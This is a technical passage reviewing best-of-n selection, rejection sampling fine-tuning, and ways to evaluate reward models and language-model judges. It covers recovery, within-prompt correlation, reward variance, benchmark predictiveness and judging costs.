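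Developers can also use these pairs to train a new reward model, and the choice of n then affects what it learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed a simple case in which the chosen answer is the best of n and the rejected answer is a separate random draw. With unlimited data and the Bradley-Terry loss, the learned score is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. If scores are continuous, that factor is n·F(s)ⁿ⁻¹, as in the previous section. The gap between answers at percentiles u and v is then:

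gap = (n − 1) × ln(u/v)

The gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 with n = 2 and 8.8 with n = 16. The new reward model would predict that people prefer the better answer 64% of the time with n = 2 and more than 99.9% of the time with n = 16. The order is right both times, but a wide gap is easier to learn from few examples because it leaves more room for error.

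A large n also narrows the range of comparisons. Suppose each pair consists of the best of n answers and a random one of the rest. With n = 2, a quarter of the pairs contain two below-median answers. With n = 16, only one pair in 65,536 does, which gives the reward model almost no training data for distinguishing a mediocre answer from a terrible one.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with n = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with n = 2. The smaller dataset needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated answers, so they recommend a large n when labels are scarce and a small n when generation is the main constraint. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, n = 2 beat n = 8 by up to ten percentage points, but they did not see this reversal on UltraFeedback.

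### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

Fine-tuning on selected answers amounts to copying a known distribution. Write q for the best-of-n distribution and p for the model in training. The average loss on selected answers is the cross-entropy of q and p, which splits into two parts:

cross-entropy(q, p) = entropy(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Training doesn't change the entropy of q, so reducing the loss means reducing the divergence between q and p. If the divergence reached zero, a single answer from the new model would be as good as the best of n from the old one. Researchers call this training best-of-n distillation. The best-of-n distribution is an attractive target because it has the highest win rate against the original model for a given divergence from it, according to earlier theory reviewed by Pukdee and colleagues.

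Repeating the process compounds the effect. If the first round works perfectly, the new model scores at most s with probability F(s)ⁿ. Taking the best of m answers from that model changes this probability to F(s)ⁿᵐ, the same as for the best of n × m answers from the original model. Two perfect rounds with 32 samples each would therefore match best-of-1,024 with only 64 samples per prompt. This helps explain why repeated rounds were so efficient in the alignment-tax research.

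Over-optimisation compounds in the same way, so a value of n that is safe for one round may not be safe over several. With n = 32, the selection pressure after two rounds could approach that of a single round with n = 1,024. The actual pressure is lower because real fine-tuning copies the target imperfectly. Retraining the reward model between rounds on answers from the latest policy also reduces the risk.

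### Uses in published models

OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, was an early example of using a reward model for best-of-n selection, in this case to choose which answer to return. Two years later, Meta made selected answers a central part of training. In *Llama 2* (2023), it sampled K answers per prompt from its latest 70-billion-parameter chat model, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. Meta used this method, called rejection sampling, on its own until the fourth version of the chat model. After that, it applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling before sampling again.

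*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3 among the later projects that used reward models to judge the quality of instruction data.

NVIDIA relied on its reward model even more heavily for Nemotron-4 340B. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, and models generated more than 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. For prompts with a checkable answer, NVIDIA used a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. For most other prompts, it first used a language model to judge which response was better, then switched to the reward model. On the hardest chat comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark, the reward model was right 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model judge.

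NVIDIA used 160,000 pairs for DPO, keeping only those with a high-quality chosen answer. It then ran three rounds of its reward-aware method on 300,000 pairs with a looser filter. Over these rounds, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 88.5% to 92.3%. On the IFEval benchmark, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. The loss, the amount of data and the filter all changed at once, so it's unclear how much the selection contributed to these gains.

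By 2025, verifiers had replaced reward models for much of the selection in mathematics and code. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, for example, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues filtered problems with definite answers by discarding any whose stated answer differed from the majority answer among K attempts. A program then computed the reward for reinforcement learning on the remaining problems. They used the reward model mainly for open-ended prompts.

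Newer alternatives also exist for open-ended tasks. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same course, describes the growing use of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that a language model checks one by one. The lecture also covers on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model grades every token. The grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token twice the probability that the student does, the grade is +0.69, and if it gives half the probability, the grade is −0.69. The student learns from every token it writes, so the developer doesn't need to sample many answers and discard most of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) both used a version with several teachers.

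### How much selection adds

In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues used Gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter chat model from Google, to write five answers to each prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, an open reward model. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on either the best answers, the worst answers, random samples, or answers written at temperature zero. The table shows the average win rate across two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4 models.

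| Training answers | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| Random sample | 13.8% | 16.8% |
| Temperature zero | 13.6% | 16.6% |
| Worst of 5 | 12.0% | 15.1% |

Selecting the best answer improved on random sampling by 0.2 percentage points for one student and 0.7 for the other. The benchmarks have only 805 and 500 prompts, so differences this small could easily be noise.

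Compared with training on random answers, training on the worst answers hurt the students more than training on the best answers helped them. The gap between worst and random made up about 90% of the gap between worst and best for the Llama student, and about 70% for the Qwen student. It would be about half if scores were roughly normal, so that the best and worst of five lay equally far from the average, and if teaching value rose steadily with the score. ArmoRM seems to have been better at spotting bad training answers than at finding the best ones, which would favour discarding the lowest-scoring answers over keeping only the highest-scoring ones.

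*OpenThoughts* also found little benefit from filtering answers. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, applied one filter at a time, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the answers that remained. For mathematics questions, training on a random half of the answers gave an average score of 41.6 across eight benchmarks, compared with 41.1 for the shortest answers, 40.0 for answers verified by a GPT model, and 41.9 for all 63,200. Some filters did better for code and science, but none clearly beat using all the answers, so the team dropped answer filtering from its final recipe.

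The filters in the main comparison did not include a reward model, so the experiment doesn't test reward-model selection directly. The teacher was also strong, so it probably gave few bad answers to remove. Checking answers may also have removed harder questions, since a teacher makes more mistakes on those. The main lesson is that a filter has to improve the remaining answers enough to make up for the lost data.

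*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trained a model to reason about images and text, reached a similar conclusion. Filtering examples by difficulty lowered performance, and so did removing very short ones, so the final recipe kept all 583,000 examples.

Filtering prompts looks more promising. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues report that their filters improved results on both reasoning problems and open-ended prompts. Together with the *OpenThoughts* results on question difficulty, this suggests that choosing the right prompts can matter more than choosing among good answers.

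There is less evidence on how rejection sampling fine-tuning compares with DPO and PPO. Llama 2 and Nemotron-4 340B were each trained with several methods in sequence, which shows that their developers found the methods complementary but not which one works best alone. Lambert notes that nobody has published a fully open reproduction of rejection sampling and suspects that training a good enough reward model involves subtle tricks.

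### Whether a higher score means better training data

Selection assumes that the highest-scoring answers are also the best to learn from. Xu and colleagues tested a related assumption, that better models make better teachers. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts and fine-tuned five small models on each set of answers.

Larger models were often worse teachers. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every student, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. Xu and colleagues compare this to giving a university textbook to a primary school pupil. They argue that a reward model can't detect the problem because its scores don't take the student into account.

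To correct for this, they propose the compatibility-adjusted reward. It divides the average reward r of a teacher's answers by a penalty that depends on L, the student's average loss on those answers before training:

adjusted reward = r / (1 + βL)

Xu and colleagues set β to 3. At this value, a teacher with an average reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0 would have an adjusted reward of 2.50, while a teacher with an average reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8 would have 2.65. The second teacher therefore ranks higher despite its lower average reward.

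The researchers then checked how well each measure predicted the teachers' actual ranking, without any fine-tuning. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no relationship. The table shows averages over the five students.

| Measure | Rank correlation with teaching value |
|---|---|
| Average reward, ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 0.57 |
| Average reward, Skywork (8 billion) | 0.80 |
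| Average reward, Skywork (27 billion) | 0.87 |
| Compatibility-adjusted reward, using Skywork (27 billion) | 0.89 |
| Answer length | 0.59 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward alone is an inadequate guide, but their conclusion applies much better to ArmoRM than to the larger Skywork model. ArmoRM's rewards predicted teaching value no better than length did. Rewards from the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model predicted it well, and adjusting them for compatibility added only 0.02. Most of that improvement came from one student model, and for another the adjusted measure was slightly worse. The choice of reward model mattered far more than the adjustment. ArmoRM also selected the answers in the best-of-five experiment, so a better reward model might have shown a larger benefit there.

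The result of the division also depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary if the model was trained on comparisons. Subtracting 8 from both rewards in the example above gives adjusted rewards of 0.50 and 0.29, which reverses the ranking. Anyone using the measure with a different reward model would have to choose both β and a zero point.

The compatibility problem also matters less when a model learns from its own answers. The model already assigns those answers high probability, so its loss on them is low. Gemma-2-2b did best with answers from its own chat version, which supports this reasoning. In Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data*, Lambert expects datasets that combine answers from many models to have a lower ceiling than filtered answers from the student itself, because the mixed datasets force the student to learn phrases it would hardly ever write. The objection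 from Xu and colleagues therefore applies mainly to choosing a teacher, and less to choosing among one model's answers.

### Loss of diversity

Repeated selection can narrow what a model writes, even when the reward model has only a slight preference, because selection depends on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gap. Suppose half of a model's answers use bullet points and half use paragraphs, and the reward model always scores bullet points slightly higher. A paragraph is then selected only if all n answers are paragraphs, which happens for about 6% of prompts when n = 4. If the model learns that distribution perfectly and the developer repeats the round, the share of paragraphs among the selected answers falls to one in 65,536.

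The wider worry is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare facts and styles while small mistakes build up. Lambert considers this worry outdated, arguing that collapse mostly affects closed loops in which a single model trains on its own unfiltered output, and that developers can avoid it by adding human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Interconnects adds that developers should accumulate data over the rounds instead of replacing it, and notes that the Llama 2 and Nemotron-4 340B teams both collected more data after every round.

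These replies are stronger for modern training as a whole than for the basic loop described at the start of this section. That loop uses one model and adds no human data, so filtering is its only protection. Filtering can stop mistakes from building up, but it can also reduce the variety of answers. *OpenMMReasoner* attributes its poor filtering results to this loss of variety.

A developer can limit the narrowing by keeping several answers per prompt. Guha and colleagues kept all 16 answers to each question in their final dataset, after finding that training on many answers to fewer questions worked about as well as training on single answers to more questions. A compromise is to discard the lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and sample at random from the rest. This removes the answers that did the most harm in the best-of-five experiment and gives the reward model's slight preferences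 much less influence.

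## What makes a reward model good enough to select with

A reward model can be good in four ways. It may pick the better answer in most preference pairs, rank a policy's answers to a prompt in the right order, give the best answer the highest score, or provide a useful signal for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection depends only on which answer gets the highest score, so a reward model can be good in one of the other ways and still select badly.

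The invented example below shows how three reward models might score four answers to one prompt.

| Answer | True quality | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Models A and B each put five of the six possible pairs in the right order. Model A swaps the top two answers, so best-of-4 selects one with a quality of 6, while Model B swaps the bottom two and still selects the best answer. Model C ranks all four correctly, but its scores are so close together that reinforcement learning with them could be slow.

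Recovery measures what such mistakes cost:

recovery = (quality of selected answer − average quality) / (quality of best answer − average quality)

The average quality here is 5.5, so model A has a recovery of 0.5/3.5, or 14%, while models B and C have 100%. With many prompts, the formula uses the average of each quality across prompts.

### How benchmarks test reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item is a preference pair, and the reward model is right if it scores the chosen answer higher. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Many of the pairs come from earlier chat evaluations, and others contrast correct code with buggy code.

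Finding the best of several answers is harder than judging a pair, because a single overrated answer can spoil the choice. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills. Its best-of-n test requires the reward model to score one winning answer above every other answer on a list. On ordinary requests for help, the open reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B judged 78.1% of pairs correctly but only 62.7% of lists.

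Models with similar accuracy on pairs can also differ greatly in how often they pick the best response from a list. On harmful requests, the reward model ArmoRM and the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, both got about 66% of pairs right, but ArmoRM picked the best response in 49.7% of lists and Gemini in 29.9%. The labels came from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample of pairs.

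RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions people had asked chatbots that no earlier benchmark had used. The table shows the six domains and the scores of the best reward model Malik and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers | Top score |
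|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Meets an exact condition, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the condition | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Reach a wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines an unsafe request | Comply with it | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
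| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Invalid answers | 81.2 |

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring red over green. Part of the Ties score therefore depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

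The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost as much as five Focus prompts. For a developer selecting answers for a particular task, the relevant domain's score is more useful.

Some of the benchmark's wrong answers are also easier to spot than those a policy would normally write. To get enough factual errors, Malik and colleagues told models to include subtle mistakes in some answers. They found that the benchmark was hardest when all the mistakes were natural. The mistakes in best-of-n selection are natural, so the benchmark may overstate how well a reward model selects.

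Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models to see what improved the score. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and the best built on its instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Combining two preference datasets worked better than using either alone. A second pass over the data sometimes helped, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

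### Whether benchmark scores predict good selection

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, using prompts from seven evaluations that covered mathematics, code, general knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models selected one answer per prompt. The reward models' average results on these evaluations correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

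This is strong evidence that the benchmark can distinguish bad selectors from good ones, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish among good ones, because a wide range of scores tends to raise a correlation. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of their own reward models. The correlation is 0.92 across all 17 but falls to 0.66 without the three very weak ones.

The choice of policy also made selection look more useful. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models first, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They picked Tulu 3 8B SFT because its answers varied more in quality. A developer with a strong policy may therefore gain less from a better reward model, at least on tasks the policy already does well.

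A reward model can also rank a benchmark's answers well but a particular policy's answers badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from their own policy and from UltraFeedback. The labels came from ArmoRM instead of people. The table shows how often the two most different reward models ranked pairs of answers correctly.

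| Source of training answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy only | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| UltraFeedback only | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The second reward model would score 13 percentage points higher on a benchmark built from UltraFeedback, but the first would probably be better at selecting this policy's answers. Before choosing a reward model, a developer should therefore sample answers from their policy and compare some of them using human judges or a correctness check.

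### Whether better selection leads to better training

The best-of-16 test measured the quality of the selected answers but not what a model learns from them. Frick and colleagues came closer to measuring this by training a model on each reward model's choices and asking people to compare the results.

Frick and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. They scored the answers with nine reward models and built a separate set of preference pairs from each model's scores. In each pair, the chosen answer was the highest-scoring one, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank. They then trained the Llama model on each set with DPO and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them.

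The table shows the ratings based on 12,190 votes, with margins of error of about ten points.

| Reward model used for selection | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
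| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four reward models produced a clear improvement. The gain from ArmoRM was within the margin of error, and the other four reward models produced no gain. The best result was 38 points above the starting model, or about a 55% win rate against it. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a rating of 1228, so a good choice of training pairs closed about three quarters of the gap between the two Llama models.

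Size was a poor guide to usefulness. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the seven-billion-parameter InternLM2 model far outperformed the 20-billion-parameter version. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings. Frick and colleagues had picked popular, high-scoring reward models, so this result again concerns the harder task of choosing among good ones.

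Accuracy on individual pairs of answers that people had compared on Chatbot Arena best predicted the final ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Using accuracy on each reward model's weaker categories, such as mathematics or coding, raised the correlation to 0.80. A reward model with one weak area may therefore be a poor choice for a mixed dataset, even if its average accuracy is high. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with the final ratings.

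These correlations come from nine reward models and one policy. The experiment used DPO, which also learns from the rejected answers, so it doesn't show how much the highest-scoring answers would help in rejection sampling fine-tuning. It also had no control trained on randomly selected answers.

Lambert proposes an experiment that would fill this gap and provides code for it. The code samples answers to GSM8K mathematics problems, fine-tunes one model on the answers a reward model selected and another on a matched random selection, and compares their accuracy. If the first model does no better, either the reward model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones or the sampled answers don't differ enough to matter. Both selections come from the same sampled answers, so a developer can test a reward model this way before building a full dataset.

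### Agreement across prompts and within them

Another common check is to correlate a scorer's ratings with trusted ratings across a large set of answers. A high correlation can overstate how well the scorer selects. Suppose a judge gives 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one. If answers to easy questions are better on average, the judge's scores will correlate with quality, even though the judge can't choose between two answers to the same question.

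Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the size of this problem. GPT-5 judged four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, scoring each answer from 0 to 100. The answers came from Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Landesberg compared the scores with the dataset's reference ratings, which are themselves only estimates of quality.

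The judge picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and recovery was 21.0%, even though the overall correlation was 0.47.

To explain the difference, Landesberg split each judge score and reference rating into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The correlation between the two sets of deviations, which is the within-prompt correlation, was just 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference ratings.

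These figures show how little the overall correlation depends on ranking answers to the same prompt. It is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation between deviations:

overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The second term is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. So a judge that ranked answers to the same prompt at random could still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

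Easy comparisons can inflate the result further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. A useful test should therefore include answers as similar to each other as those the policy produces.

### How well the correlation predicts recovery

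In the simple model from the discussion of best-of-n selection, recovery equals ρ, the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. This predicts 27% recovery in Landesberg's main experiment, but the measured recovery was 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to tied scores and to real scores and quality not following a normal distribution.

Landesberg also tested five judges on about 500 prompts. The prediction was within six percentage points for all of them.

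| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is therefore a useful first estimate of recovery, but it can be badly wrong. On 300 RewardBench 2 prompts, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%, probably because answers there are either right or wrong instead of varying smoothly in quality. In a trial on 24 prompts with four fresh answers from a single policy, the correlation was 0.29 but recovery was only 2.2%. That figure is very uncertain with so few prompts, but the trial resembles ordinary best-of-n selection more closely than the main experiment does. Measuring recovery directly is safer when enough trusted ratings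 are available.

### Ties and pairwise comparison

The GPT-5 judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. Two answers to the same prompt received the same score 66.5% of the time. When several answers tie for the highest score, the selector has to pick one at random. In Landesberg's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the selected answer is their average, about 0.74.

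Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can reveal preferences that don't show up when it scores each answer separately. Landesberg tested both methods on 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores tied but the reference ratings differed, the judge nearly always chose one answer and was right 78.5% of the time.

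The advantage of comparing answers in pairs did not carry over reliably to four answers. When the judge compared all six possible pairs for each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3%, versus 26.2% from separate scores, and GPT-5's was 68.6%, versus 79.8%. Comparing pairs also used at least twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was far above the 21.0% in the main experiment, so the results seem to depend heavily on the sample.

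Averaging several scores for each answer is another way to break ties. In a trial with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave most of that gain with an average of 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

Ties are mainly a problem for judges that write their scores as whole numbers. A trained reward model's scores have many decimal places, so exact ties between different answers should be rare. The difference between overall and within-prompt correlation still matters because preference training doesn't set a common zero point across prompts. A reward model could therefore have a low overall correlation with quality and still select well among answers to the same prompt.

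### Why reinforcement learning needs more than the right order

Because best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which answer it selects. Landesberg confirmed this by adjusting judges' scores, without changing their order, to match the reference ratings more closely. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed. Methods that use the size of the scores, such as fixed thresholds and soft best-of-n, depend on the scale.

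Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A basic policy-gradient update makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the policy's average and less probable if it is below. In the invented example at the start of this section, model C's scores average 0.515, so its best answer is only 0.015 above average. Model B's best answer is 1.5 above average, so the update toward it is 100 times as strong.

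Multiplying all of model C's scores by 100 would solve this problem, and developers commonly put rewards on a standard scale. Rescaling doesn't help if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes and very different scores to answers it rarely writes. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the average variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

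One experiment included a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers similar scores. Its scores were a compressed version of ArmoRM's, which served as the measure of true quality. Even on a standard scale, the variance of the compressed scores was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained reward models. Reinforcement learning improved true quality much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For best-of-n selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

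High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise as much. The best reward model also varied from one policy to another.

Malik and colleagues found a similar split between selection and reinforcement learning when they ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table groups their results. Its last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

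| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with similar prompts in both training stages | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, but trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

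PPO results levelled off at about 60 for the nine models in the first row, although the models' benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best selection results, but PPO with them produced only small gains. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model, so a difference in later training alone was enough to limit the gains from PPO.

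The reason is unclear. The Llama-based reward models were good at selecting Tulu's answers before PPO, so the problem probably isn't a general inability to rank them. Their scores may have varied too little on the PPO prompts, or they may have made more mistakes as training changed the policy's answers. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to follow the training recipe of a benchmark's top reward model with their own policy, rather than simply use that reward model. For selection, they consider the benchmark score a reasonable guide.

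### Individual preferences

All these tests assume that one answer is better for everyone, or at least for most people. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on answers that suit one particular person. It used 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that avoided them.

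Human annotators rated both the chosen and the rejected answers highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But for meeting the person's wishes, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, had the highest accuracy of any scorer in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%. The best reward model that outputs a single number reached 74.95%.

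In the main test, the scorers saw the question and the answers but nothing about the person, so accuracy above 50% shows how much individual preferences overlap with general ideas of a good answer. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful on average, which may have made them easier to spot. Adding the person's past questions to the input made the scorers less accurate. They did better when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely preferences, and were often more accurate than with no personal information.

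Ma and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts the results of best-of-16 selection and PPO. It predicted them better than two earlier sets of personalised comparisons did, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. With only six reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. A developer building a dataset for a particular group would do better to test a reward model on comparisons made by members of that group.

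## The argument that reward models could replace language-model judges

Many chat benchmarks grade a model by having a stronger language model read its answers. In 2024, Lambert suggested that reward models could do this work instead. The argument, from Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Popular chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, rely on language-model judges, which cost money to run.
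2. A reward model scores an answer in one pass, while a judge writes many tokens before it reaches a verdict.
3. Reward models pick the better of two answers more reliably than judges do.
4. Replacing judges with reward models could therefore make these benchmarks, and the labelling of synthetic preference data, "orders of magnitude cheaper".

The first premise reflects the circumstances of academic labs at the time. One run of AlpacaEval cost between $5 and $15 in judge fees, according to Interconnects' *Evaluations*. Training cost far more, but many academic labs trained on free computing credits and had no similar source of free judging.

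The third premise came from the leaderboard of RewardBench, which Lambert had helped to build. Lambert attributed the reward models' lead to their specialising in judging, while most language-model judges are general assistants. The conclusion depended on reward models keeping that lead, and Lambert had doubts that they would. Earlier in 2024, Lambert had written in Interconnects that judges would probably become at least as good in the long term, because so much investment goes into models that generate text.

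Lambert also liked that a reward model needs no judging instructions. A researcher who suspects a political bias can write two answers that differ only in viewpoint and compare their scores. A judge can compare the same two answers, but its verdict also depends on how the researcher words the request. However, a reward model's standard is fixed once training ends. A researcher who cares only about factual accuracy can instruct a judge to ignore style, but has no reliable way to make a reward model do the same.

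### What judging costs

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and each prompt and its answer total 600 tokens. For each answer, a judge also reads 200 tokens of instructions, then writes a 200-token explanation ending in a score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists prices for five judge models. One of them, GPT-5.4, costs $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so reading 800,000 tokens costs $2 and writing 200,000 costs $3.

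An open reward model has no standard price, because anyone can run it on their own hardware. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the table uses an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens. This matches the input price of GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest of the five judges.

| Scorer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 600,000 | 0 | $0.12 |
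| GPT-5.4 nano | 800,000 | 200,000 | $0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 800,000 | 200,000 | $1.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 800,000 | 200,000 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 800,000 | 200,000 | $5.00 |

GPT-5.4 costs about 42 times as much as the reward model, mostly because it is a larger model, not because it writes text. If the reward model cost as much per token read as GPT-5.4, its bill would be $1.50, and GPT-5.4 would be only 3.3 times as expensive. The remaining factor of 12.5 is the difference in price per token read. A developer can get much of that saving by switching to a small judge such as GPT-5.4 nano, which costs only 3.4 times as much as the reward model.

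Language-model judges cost more when they write more. The Arena-Hard judge writes its own answer to the prompt before it compares the two candidates. Suppose GPT-5.4 does this in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the answer it reads first, and each time reads 1,300 tokens and writes 800. Judging 1,000 prompts would then cost $30.50. A reward model could score both sets of answers for $0.24, so the judge would cost 127 times as much.

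The claimed savings of orders of magnitude therefore hold against a large judge that writes long judgments, but not against a small one that writes short ones. The absolute savings are modest in either case. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the cost of a language model's judgment at a cent or less, compared with $5 for a person's, so replacing people with language-model judges saved far more than replacing those judges with reward models could.

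### Cheaper ways to use a judge

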